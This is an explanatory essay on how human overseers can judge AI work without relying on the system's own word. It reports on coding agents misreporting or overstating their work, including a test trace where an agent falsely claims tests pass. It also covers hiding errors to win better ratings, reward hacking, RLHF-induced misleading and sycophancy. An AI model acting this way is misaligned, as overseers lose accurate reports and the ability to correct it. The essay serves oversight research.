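# What human overseers can judge without taking an AI system's word for it

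## How people rate and supervise AI systems

People judge the work of AI systems for two main purposes. Companies that build the systems pay people to score or compare outputs, and use the results to train later versions. Once a system is in use, the people who gave it a task, or who are responsible for the result, review the output and decide whether to accept it. An overseer is anyone whose job is to judge an AI system's work and who has the power to correct it. A rater is an overseer who scores or compares outputs, usually to produce training data.

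Much of what an overseer knows about an AI system's work may come from the system itself. When a programmer asks an AI system to fix a bug, its output includes a message reporting that the bug is fixed. How much weight the programmer should give that message depends on what else they can examine. In training, it also depends on how the overseer's verdict is used afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

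The best-known way to train an AI system on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody can write down a scoring rule for "a helpful answer", so RLHF estimates one from people's choices between answers.

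*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training AI systems on human judgments, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared two clips of a system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the system trained on the predictions. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers had no obvious formula.

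Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the method over to general-purpose language models at OpenAI. Their recipe for InstructGPT has three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and a rater ranks them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which of any two answers the rater would prefer. Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
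3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it scores higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step one, because a model that pushes hard enough against the reward model will find its mistakes.

In step three, the reward model scores the answers, and no human reads them. The raters' judgment affects the model being trained only through the reward model's predictions of how they would rate each answer.

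The reward model gives each output a number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's reward is higher than B's by 1, the formula gives a chance of about 73% that raters will choose A. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

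When a reward model is fitted to comparisons, only the difference between two outputs' rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. The comparisons therefore rank outputs but don't set a level at which an output is good enough. A rater who compares two false answers still picks one as better. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, but neither option means that both are bad.

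Raters also make mistakes and disagree. The 2017 version of the method assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward option never rises above 95%, however large the gap in reward. In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one of several components of this stage of training. A newer method takes its reward from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Raters then don't have to judge whether the program passes, but passing doesn't establish whether the tests covered what the user cared about or whether the system described its work accurately.

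### Who the overseers are

The people who rate AI outputs for training are often contractors. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40, picked them with a screening test, and gave them detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. Such a rater sees a prompt that somebody else wrote and has to guess what that person wanted. The rater's corrections also change the system only when combined with many others in the next round of training.

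People who review the work of a deployed system usually know what they asked for, and they can immediately reject the work or try it out. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient oversight more than perfect oversight, and one of their rules of thumb was to treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

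Other people oversee AI systems because a law or an employer makes them responsible. The European Union's AI Act requires that humans keep meaningful control over high-risk AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize such frameworks for assuming that oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. A head of engineering may sign off a release without opening the changed files, relying on the word of a reviewer who may have relied on the AI agent's word.

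One person can fill more than one of these roles. A user who clicks "thumbs up" under a chatbot's reply is reviewing work and may also be producing training data, perhaps without thinking about it.

### What a coding agent hands back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Some time later the agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. Several things may reach the overseer:

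- the changed code, usually as a list of the lines that the agent added and removed;
- a summary, such as "Fixed the bug. All tests pass.";
- an explanation of what caused the bug and why the change cures it;
- a log of the commands that the agent ran and what came back, which counts as an independent record only if the agent cannot write or edit it;
- the program's later behaviour, once somebody runs it.

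An overseer can read a coding agent's summary of its work in seconds, but reading the code may take an hour, and how the code behaves later may not be known for weeks. By late 2026 agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an overseer rarely watches all the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers handing over a job and coming back to a report. The report then becomes the main account of what the agent did.

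A rating form might ask whether the work is correct, whether it is safe, whether the agent was honest, and whether this is what the user wanted. These questions require very different knowledge. The InstructGPT form asked raters to score overall quality from 1 to 7, then to answer yes or no on whether the output followed the instruction, made things up, contained violent content, or gave harmful advice. An earlier version had asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it made raters speculate too much about how people would eventually use the output. They also gave up on measuring honesty directly, because that would mean comparing the model's statement with its belief, and they had no way to determine the belief. Instead, they measured whether statements were true.

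The agent's short report is harder to judge than it looks, because "all tests pass" can be accurate while the bug remains. *DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception by AI agents, includes a scenario designed to induce such a report. In the trace it prints, the agent diagnoses a fault but never changes the file. The agent notes in its reasoning that the list of changes is empty and that the visible tests do not cover the faulty case. It then reports "All tests passing," and a hidden test later fails.

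Milder versions occur in ordinary use. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user was waiting for never arrived. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a mock-up of the software it was meant to run in. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Both agents had really run the tests, but the results did not establish what they told the user.

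Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and the researchers present the figure as a description of their sample, not as a general rate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About 23% of these episodes involved misreported work, and that share grew over the study period even as the episodes became less frequent overall. Their method catches only what a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation, so it would miss a false report that the developer believed.

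*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a different kind of test. The test covered 14 set-ups of coding agents working on small projects that contained a tempting shortcut. The agents rarely took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and most set-ups never did so in 12 runs. This is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues, who counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, including a wrong number or an unproven diagnosis, while the shortcut test measured one particular failure in a small project. Agents seem to overstate their work often but rarely pretend to have done it, and an overseer who reads only the summary will have trouble detecting either.

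### What training does with the verdict

A wrong rating in training changes what the system does next time, whereas a developer who wrongly accepts a report may damage only one project.

Suppose a coding agent tries twice to fix a bug and fails both times. In one report, it says that it doesn't know the cause and that a test still fails. In the other, it falsely says that it fixed the bug and that all the tests pass. A rater with ten minutes and no easy way to run the program may well prefer the second report. If enough raters do, the reward model scores such reports higher, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. The procedure doesn't distinguish ratings based on the code from ratings based on what the report says about the code. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the false report only has to score better.

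*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that tries to install software and fails. In one version the error message appears on the screen, and in the other the assistant has sent it where the user will not see it. The user sees no error in the second version, assumes the installation worked, and rates it higher, so training on such ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors.

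This is called reward hacking. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as looking proficient by the chosen measure while falling short by human standards. It can happen without a human judge. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what software tools would return, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate.

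Researchers disagree about how strongly ordinary RLHF pushes in this direction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with programming experience to judge programs that a language model wrote before and after RLHF. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although those programs were hardly more often correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training reward came from an automated stand-in for a hurried rater, which approved any program that passed the two easiest tests.

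A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The model received about a third of the programming problems with their endings missing. In a companion experiment on questions about long stories, the reward model scored arguments about a story without access to the text, and the language model received only a fragment of it. When the critics gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human judges.

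The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measured how much misleading that incentive causes in practice. A judge that saw only the argument could reward only persuasiveness. Most of the accuracy gain in the critics' corrected version came from giving the judge the story again, which made it possible for right answers to score higher than wrong ones.

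In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. In *expanding on sycophancy*, it added that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which may have contributed in combination with other changes. These users often see very little of the work behind an answer. Lang and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT answers from the web, users rate the answer without having seen the pages it drew on.

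## What it means to rely on a system's testimony

Testimony is a statement that a listener accepts without checking it, because the speaker made it. When a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and the developer closes the ticket based only on that report, the developer has relied on testimony. Exhibited evidence is material a system provides that the overseer can inspect without believing the system, such as a quotation, a proof or a program the overseer can run.

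An overseer can rely on a message as testimony or use it to find evidence to check. Suppose an agent writes that it changed line 40 because that line crashed the program whenever a list was empty. A developer can use the message just to find the line, then compare the old version with the new one and work out what happens with an empty list. A developer who doesn't open the file is taking the agent's word for both the change and the reason for it.

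### Most knowledge rests on other people's word

Relying on testimony is normal. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and several groups then analysed it to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If people could know only what they had fully checked themselves, nobody would know the result of that experiment.

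Hardwig argues that a person who lacks the evidence for a claim can still believe it rationally if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Their reasons concern whether the other person is competent and has done the necessary work. The chain can run through several people, but someone at the end must have the evidence. Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the outcome, lying, or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument directly.

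Hardwig held that reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but keeps the rest of Hardwig's view. Almassi's position is more useful for an overseer because it means that a report from a reliable source makes the claim more probable, and the overseer can then judge by how much.

An overseer can rely on a system's testimony without making a mistake. Dependence is undue when a verdict rests on the system's statements and the overseer has no independent reason to think them reliable. A record of earlier reports that other people checked would be an independent reason, but the system's assurance that it worked carefully would not.

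### A test for dependence

An overseer can test whether a verdict rests on the system's word by asking whether the verdict would change if the system had asserted the opposite and everything the overseer can check had stayed the same. A developer who approves a fix after reading an agent's message that "all tests pass" would probably have rejected the same code after reading "two tests fail", so the approval rests on the agent's word. If the developer runs the tests instead, the results don't depend on what the agent wrote.

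The test detects dependence, but it can't show whether the dependence is undue, since the overseer may have good reasons to trust the system. It also exaggerates dependence when the reversed statement is an admission of failure. If an agent nearly always reports success, a statement that its own fix doesn't work is surprising, and a sensible developer would look again even after a clean test run. In such cases it is better to imagine the statement missing than reversed. Overseers can do this in practice by judging the work before they open the summary.

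Some kinds of material are harder to classify than a one-line report.

A reader who checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it can judge the proof valid without relying on what the system says about it. But if a step is justified "by a standard result" and the reader doesn't look the result up, they are taking the system's word for it. Someone must also confirm that the theorem is the one they needed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that it meets its specification. The proof depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code, and it can't show that the specification is the right one.

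An AI system can quote an article accurately but selectively. A reader can open the article and confirm that it contains the quoted sentence, but the next paragraph may retract it. A reader who checks only that sentence is taking the system's word that the rest of the article agrees with it.

**A test suite that the system wrote.** When a developer runs the tests and they pass, the pass is exhibited evidence. Whether those tests would have caught the bug is another matter. As Ghanem points out, tests that come from the same process as the code inherit its assumptions about what the code should do. Let b be the chance that the code for a given task contains a flaw, and t the chance that the tests miss such a flaw. If the two kinds of failure are independent within any one task, the share of tasks in which a flaw gets through is

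P(escape) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the tests tend to miss flaws on the same tasks where the code tends to have them. Suppose b and t both average 10%. If they were unrelated across tasks, flaws would get through in 1% of tasks. If all the failures fall in the hardest fifth of tasks, where b and t are both 50%, flaws get through in 5%. A developer can reduce the problem by writing one test directly from the original bug report.

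If an AI agent can edit its log, an overseer should treat the log as part of the agent's testimony, because an agent that reported the opposite might have written a different log to match. When the overseer imagines the agent reporting the opposite, they should therefore imagine the log reversed too. A log that the agent can't edit is exhibited evidence, which the overseer can judge without taking the agent's word for it.

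### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists have studied similar problems, in which one person has information and another must make a decision. In "cheap talk", the speaker can say anything, including a lie, without penalty. In "verifiable disclosure", the speaker can withhold information but cannot falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum, since lying is often possible but carries a penalty. A coding agent's summary is close to cheap talk, while a protected log that the agent can attach or withhold is close to verifiable disclosure.

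Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk between a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the message. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by changing alone. In every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

How much a message can convey depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests differ. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, gives the formula for a standard case that can be applied to rating. Suppose the quality of some work lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to give a score equal to the quality, the sender wants a score 0.1 higher, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from the score it wants. The sender can then credibly convey only whether the quality is above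 or below 0.3, and the receiver gives the score in the middle of that range, 0.65 if above or 0.15 if below. A sender whose work is worth exactly 0.3 wants a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the sender wants a score 0.25 or more above the true quality, no message conveys anything about the quality.

When a receiver can only accept or reject, and the sender always wants acceptance, the sender's messages are uninformative. The same is true of an AI system's reports, even if the system has no motive, when training has led it to report success whether or not the work succeeded.

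When disclosures can be verified, silence can be informative. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesperson who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything concealed is bad, so the salesperson does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman, whose article appeared the same year.

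Suppose every product has a certified grade from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and buyers know that each seller has a certificate to show.

1. If every seller hid the grade, buyers would treat each product as average, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing theirs.
2. Buyers would then know that a hidden grade is 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs.
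3. A hidden grade would now be 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would show theirs.
4. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain from showing the grade, and buyers would treat silence as a 1.

The argument fails if buyers don't know what the seller could have shown. Milgrom notes that his result assumes buyers can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Suppose half of the products were never graded and are worth 3 on average, and buyers can't tell them from products with hidden grades. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 then benefit from hiding their grades, because products without a visible grade are worth about 2.6 on average. A seller with a 3 still shows it, but buyers value a product with a hidden 1 at about 2.6.

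The same applies to a coding agent. If a developer knows that the agent ran the project's required test suite, missing results are a bad sign. If the developer doesn't know whether the agent ran some slow tests, silence about them could mean that the agent skipped them or that they failed. An overseer can make silence more informative by telling the agent, before the work starts, which results to report.

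Milgrom also considers a buyer who knows how much information exists but can take in only a few facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Selective quotation works the same way, so an overseer who treats the quotations as a fair sample will be misled even though every one of them is real.

### How far a report should change the verdict

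Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on these differences. It is simplest with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this if the fix works ÷ chance of seeing this if it fails)

Suppose a developer judges from an agent's earlier work that a fix has a 0.7 chance of working, or odds of 7 to 3. The agent then reports that all tests pass. If it would report this whether or not the fix worked, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.7. If the developer then opens a protected log whose contents are 20 times as likely if the fix works as if it doesn't, the odds become 140 to 3, a probability of about 0.98.

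An agent that can edit the log could undo much of that gain. Suppose a clean log normally appears for 80% of working fixes and 4% of failed ones, which gives the ratio of 20. If the agent overwrites enough bad logs that 40% of failed fixes have clean ones, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability to 0.82.

Many systems will fall between always reporting success and always reporting accurately. Suppose an agent reports success for 95% of working fixes and 60% of failed ones, and otherwise reports failure. A report of success raises the probability that the fix works from 0.7 to only 0.79, while a report of failure lowers it to 0.23. An overseer can therefore consistently take the agent's reports of failure seriously and give its reports of success little weight.

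The calculation also shows how much selection can weaken evidence. Suppose an assistant recommends a builder and quotes three favourable reviews out of 20, all genuine. The reader wants to know whether the builder pleases 80% of customers or only 30%. Three reviews drawn at random would all be favourable 51% of the time if the rate is 80% and 2.7% of the time if it is 30%, a ratio of about 19. But if the assistant looks for favourable reviews, it will find at least three 96% of the time even when the rate is 30%. The ratio is then barely above 1, so the reader learns almost nothing about the rate from the three quotations, even though they are accurate.

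### How auditors treat management's statements

Financial auditors have to judge accounts that a company's managers prepared, using information the managers largely control. Auditors in more than 130 jurisdictions use auditing standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Two of these, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 580 on written statements from management, deal with a problem much like the one facing an AI's overseers.

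Under ISA 500, questioning managers can provide important evidence and may reveal an error in the accounts. The Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), adds that inquiry alone is ordinarily not enough to show that the accounts contain no material misstatement. This matches the difference between admissions and assurances in the coding example.

The standard also offers some rules of thumb about reliability, with a warning that they have exceptions:

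- evidence from independent sources outside the company is more reliable;
- evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how people prepare and maintain it;
- what an auditor observes directly is more reliable than what the auditor infers or hears about;
- documents are more reliable than oral statements, and originals more reliable than copies.

An auditor who uses a company's own information must consider whether it is accurate and whether it is complete, which require different checks. The auditor can check for overstated debts by examining those on the company's books, but this won't reveal debts the company left out. IAASA suggests looking for those in later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Similarly, a developer can't find changes an agent failed to mention by checking the ones in its summary, but can find them by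 comparing the whole project before and after the agent's work.

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018) covers written representations, the letters in which managers confirm, for example, that they have given the auditor all relevant information. Under the standard, auditors must obtain certain representations, but these are never sufficient evidence on their own. Even a reliable letter doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor has to gather.

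Auditors still ask for the letters because a written request may make managers think harder about the answer. A refusal or a change of wording can also point to a problem, since the auditor asked for something specific. On some matters, there is no good substitute for asking managers. For example, an auditor can't conclude that they handed over everything relevant without asking them whether they did.

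If management's letter conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict. If that fails, the auditor must reconsider management's competence and integrity, and how far to trust everything else management has said or supplied. IAASA requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion on the accounts when doubts about integrity make the core representations unreliable, or when managers refuse to give them. Similarly, an overseer who catches a false claim in an agent's report could reasonably recheck the other claims as well as correcting that one.

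Unlike a coding agent, a manager who signs a false letter can lose a job or face prosecution. This is a reason to give an agent's assurances less weight than a manager's, unless other evidence supports them.

These rules are changing, but the changes don't give management's word more weight. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. The consultation closes on December 15, 2026, and the board aims to finish the new standard in late 2027. IAASB's revised fraud standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), is already final and applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. It requires auditors to design their procedures without a bias towards confirming or contradicting what management asserts.

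### Is any judgment free of testimony?

A sceptic might object that nobody can meet this standard. A developer who runs the tests relies on the people who wrote the compiler and the testing software, and one who reads a protected log relies on whoever protected it. Hardwig similarly argues that checking one expert by asking others extends a person's dependence on experts rather than ending it.

This would be a good objection to a rule against all testimony, but undue dependence means only relying on the system under judgment without an independent reason to believe it. The people who wrote the compiler know nothing about this particular bug fix, and many others use their software and would notice if it often went wrong. If the agent had said the opposite about its fix, the compiler would have produced the same program, so the developer's trust in the compiler doesn't make it easier for a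 false report to be believed.

Hardwig's reasons for refusing to defer to an expert also apply to systems trained with RLHF, whose reports resemble those of an expert with a stake in the verdict.

The objection is harder to answer when the system knows more than the overseer. Hardwig argues that people who insist on thinking for themselves about everything end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Likewise, an overseer who overrules a system that is right 99% of the time will usually be wrong. But the overseer needs evidence that the system is that accurate. If specialists check a random sample of an agent's reports and find 99% of them accurate, other overseers have an independent reason to believe the rest, and their dependence on the agent isn't undue.

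That evidence covers only the version of the agent that the specialists checked. If raters stop checking because past reports were accurate, further training may make the reports less reliable, so the specialists would have to keep checking samples from each new version.

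## What can reasonably be demanded of the people who judge

Voters judge their government in elections, even though they depend on other people's word for most of what they know about it. Democratic theorists have argued for about a century over how much voters can sensibly be asked to judge. One answer is the reasonable-demands principle, the view that an institution should ask people only for judgments they can make well with the time, knowledge and help they have. The principle is more a family of views than one theorist's doctrine, and its supporters disagree about which judgments people can make well.

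The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to stating the principle when it describes interest-group pluralism, a view the political scientist Robert Dahl made an influential early argument for. Pluralists limit citizens' tasks to ones they can perform reasonably well. A farmer, for example, judges candidates by their promises on crop prices, which farmers understand from daily life. Bargaining between groups then settles policy. Other theorists share the worry that citizens are asked to understand too much. Some want a smaller state, so that voters have less to understand. Others would leave policy to an elite and let voters step in only when the elite fails badly.

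### Lippmann's bystanders

The best-known early version of this argument is by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) attacked the ideal of the "omnicompetent citizen", who knows what is going on and has an opinion worth expressing on every public question. He spent most of his time following public affairs and still couldn't live up to this ideal, and he had never met a president or a professor who came close.

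He read a civics textbook that covered twelve problems of city government in eleven pages. It gave the reader no rule for deciding whether to spend Thursday on the Brooklyn subways or the Manchurian Railway. He thought better schooling wouldn't solve this, because public problems change faster than teachers can teach them.

For Lippmann, the members of the public are bystanders. They arrive late, see a small part of a dispute and have to decide whom to support. They can do this sensibly if they look for "coarse signs", which a person can recognise without understanding the substance of the dispute:

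- In an election, voters can support the people in office when things are going well and the opposition when things are going badly.
- In a confused dispute, the public can note which side is least willing to submit its whole claim to an inquiry and accept the result.
- When somebody proposes a new rule, the public can check whether it includes a way to settle disputes about its meaning, a way to amend it, and a requirement to give notice of amendments. A treaty that promises to evacuate a territory under certain conditions fails this test if it provides no way to establish whether those conditions hold.

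Lippmann acknowledged that these tests have weaknesses. If every side accepts an inquiry, the second test can't tell them apart, and a sincere party may still propose something foolish. Where no usable test exists, he thought the public should stay neutral, because intervening would probably do more harm than good. The public's proper role extends as far as its ability to judge, which can grow if someone finds better tests or people get more practice.

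### Choosing aims or judging results

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the Christiano who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences) gives citizens a larger role. His *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019) restates his earlier view that citizens should choose society's aims, including the trade-offs between them, while the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. Knowing which tax would most help the poorest people takes expertise, but nobody is generally recognised as an expert on whether helping them should come first. How reliably people judge values is a separate question.

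Christiano now considers this account incomplete, because citizens who choose the aims also need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing them, which requires knowing the facts.

Landa and Pevnick (2020), two political theorists at New York University, base an objection on this gap in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*. They imagine that citizens tell their representatives to make racial differences in wealth as small as possible. The differences shrink, and the representatives say that nobody could have done better. A citizen without considerable expertise can't tell whether that is true. The line between aims and means is also open to dispute. Legislators might defend a law banning both handguns and abortion as a means of saving innocent lives, but many citizens would regard the rights it removed as ends in themselves.

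Landa and Pevnick propose that voters judge officials by the results of their policies, which political scientists call retrospective voting. In a draft chapter for a later book, Landa and Pevnick (2022) give three reasons the voter's task is easier than the official's. Officials have to compare many possible policies, while voters judge only the one or few that officials chose. Voters judge after some of the consequences have appeared. They can also draw on what happened to them and their own communities, whereas an official has to estimate the effects on everyone. For example, it is easier to know that the economy is doing badly than how to fix it.

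This arrangement depends on two incentives. The first, which Landa and Pevnick call pivotality, is that a legislator's vote is far more likely than a citizen's to decide the outcome, so a legislator has more reason to study the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one widely accepted estimate that a single vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter, the expected gain from casting the right vote is a hundredth of a cent, too little to justify an hour of reading. If the voter also counts an equal benefit to each of 300 million other people, the expected gain rises to about $30,000, so the result depends heavily on how much voters care about others.

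The second incentive is accountability, since officials who want to stay in office have to consider how voters will judge the results. Landa and Pevnick argue that neither incentive is enough without the other. Someone whose decisions matter may act in their own interest if they answer to nobody, while a person who answers for a result that thousands of people produced together has little reason to make an effort, because their contribution barely affects it.

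Voters don't have to watch officials constantly for this to work. Where the press is free and government is open, officials know that voters could easily find out about misconduct. Landa and Pevnick argue that this threat makes officials behave better even when few voters look. Officials who have to explain their votes also create a record that journalists and opponents can compare with the facts. All of this requires someone other than the people in office to control the election rules. Landa and Pevnick's finished book, *Representative Democracy* (2025), defends elected government against direct democracy, selection by lot and rule by merit. They describe what a well-designed democracy could achieve and admit that many existing ones fall short.

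Kevin Elliott's *Democracy for Busy People* (2023) points out that the same demand can be reasonable for one citizen and unreasonable for another. Elliott's "paradox of empowerment" is that reforms meant to give citizens more power can leave busy people with less. If a city opens its budget to public meetings, for example, people with free evenings will attend and gain more influence than those who work late or care for children. Elliott therefore wants to make citizenship undemanding, and trusts elections and parties more than new opportunities to deliberate.

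Boult's *The Epistemic Responsibilities of Citizens in a Democracy* surveys the whole debate and sorts theories by two questions. The first is whether taking part in democracy gives citizens a responsibility to be informed or to reason well. The second is whether citizens tend to be competent in these ways.

| | Citizens tend to be competent | Citizens tend not to be competent |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part creates such responsibilities | Optimism | Pessimism |
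| Taking part creates no such responsibilities | Non-epistemicism | Non-epistemicism |

A critic can answer a pessimist about voters by showing that citizens know more than they seem to, or that they need to know less than the pessimist assumes. Boult thinks many pessimists neglect the second reply because they assume that a competent voter needs detailed knowledge of economics and the structure of government. Lippmann, Elliott, and Landa and Pevnick pursue this reply by changing the citizen's task.

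### The argument and its premises

The case for the reasonable-demands principle can be set out in four steps:

1. A verdict has value only if it tracks what it is about, meaning that it would have been different if the facts had been different.
2. People can track the answers to some questions but not to others.
3. An institution that asks them the other questions gets noise or deference.
4. Institutions should therefore ask people the questions they can track.

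The first premise is too strong as a claim about elections. Some theorists value a fair vote because it gives everyone an equal say, however little the voters know. Lippmann justified majority rule as a substitute for civil war, since it lets the larger side win without a fight. A vote can serve both purposes without tracking anything. The premise is much more plausible for verdicts that people use as information, such as a jury's finding that a witness was at the scene.

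Surveys of political knowledge seem to support the second premise, but they measure what people can recall on the spot. The legal scholar Ilya Somin cites a 2006 poll in which only 42% of Americans could name the three branches of the federal government, yet a voter may not need that fact to judge how a government has done. Boult also cites research by Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia, in which results changed significantly when people got a dollar for each correct answer or had 24 hours to reply. Whether someone can track the answer to a question therefore depends partly on their time, reward and available help.

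People can also rely on others to keep track of things for them. Christiano drives his car without worrying because his mechanic thinks it is fine. People answer questions about the food they eat and the machines they use about as badly as questions about politics, yet they still manage to eat and drive. He concludes that what matters is whether a society is organised so that such shortcuts tend to be good ones. A driver who trusts a dishonest mechanic uses the same shortcut and gets a worse result.

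The third premise leaves out bias, which can do much more damage than noise. The Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, shows the difference. Suppose 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, the majority will be right half the time. If something misleads them all in the same direction, so that each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

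Deference undermines the theorem in another way, because the votes are no longer independent. If all 101 people repeat what one newspaper told them, the majority is right exactly as often as the newspaper. The newspaper may be right very often, but the vote adds no information to what it reported and can't reveal its mistakes.

Even with these repairs, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. If people can't track the answer to a question, an institution could teach them, give them more time and better help, or ask someone else. Splitting a hard question into easy ones helps only if somebody can combine the answers, and the questions people can track may leave out what matters most. Landa and Pevnick raise the second problem for proposals to let randomly chosen citizens decide one issue at a time. An assembly that has studied only healthcare may find the best way to improve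 it, but it can't judge whether the money would do more good in schools.

A more defensible conclusion is that institutions should ask people about what they can track and give the remaining questions to someone those people can hold to account. The strength of this conclusion depends on how well people can actually hold that person to account.

### Does the principle lead to blind deference?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), criticises proposals to improve decisions by taking them away from citizens. If experts or a randomly chosen assembly decide, everyone else has to obey without any control over the decisions, which Lafont calls blind deference. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can get a second opinion or leave, but a citizen can't opt out of the law in the same way. On this view, citizens who defer blindly no longer govern themselves, even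 if the decisions are good.

Landa and Pevnick accept this as an objection to government by lot, in which citizens outside the assembly never have to assess its work. They argue that it doesn't apply to elections, because voters judge the results for themselves and can remove the people responsible. Christiano's demand for reasonable confidence similarly answers part of Lafont's concern, because citizens who can tell that officials have abandoned their aims don't have to defer blindly.

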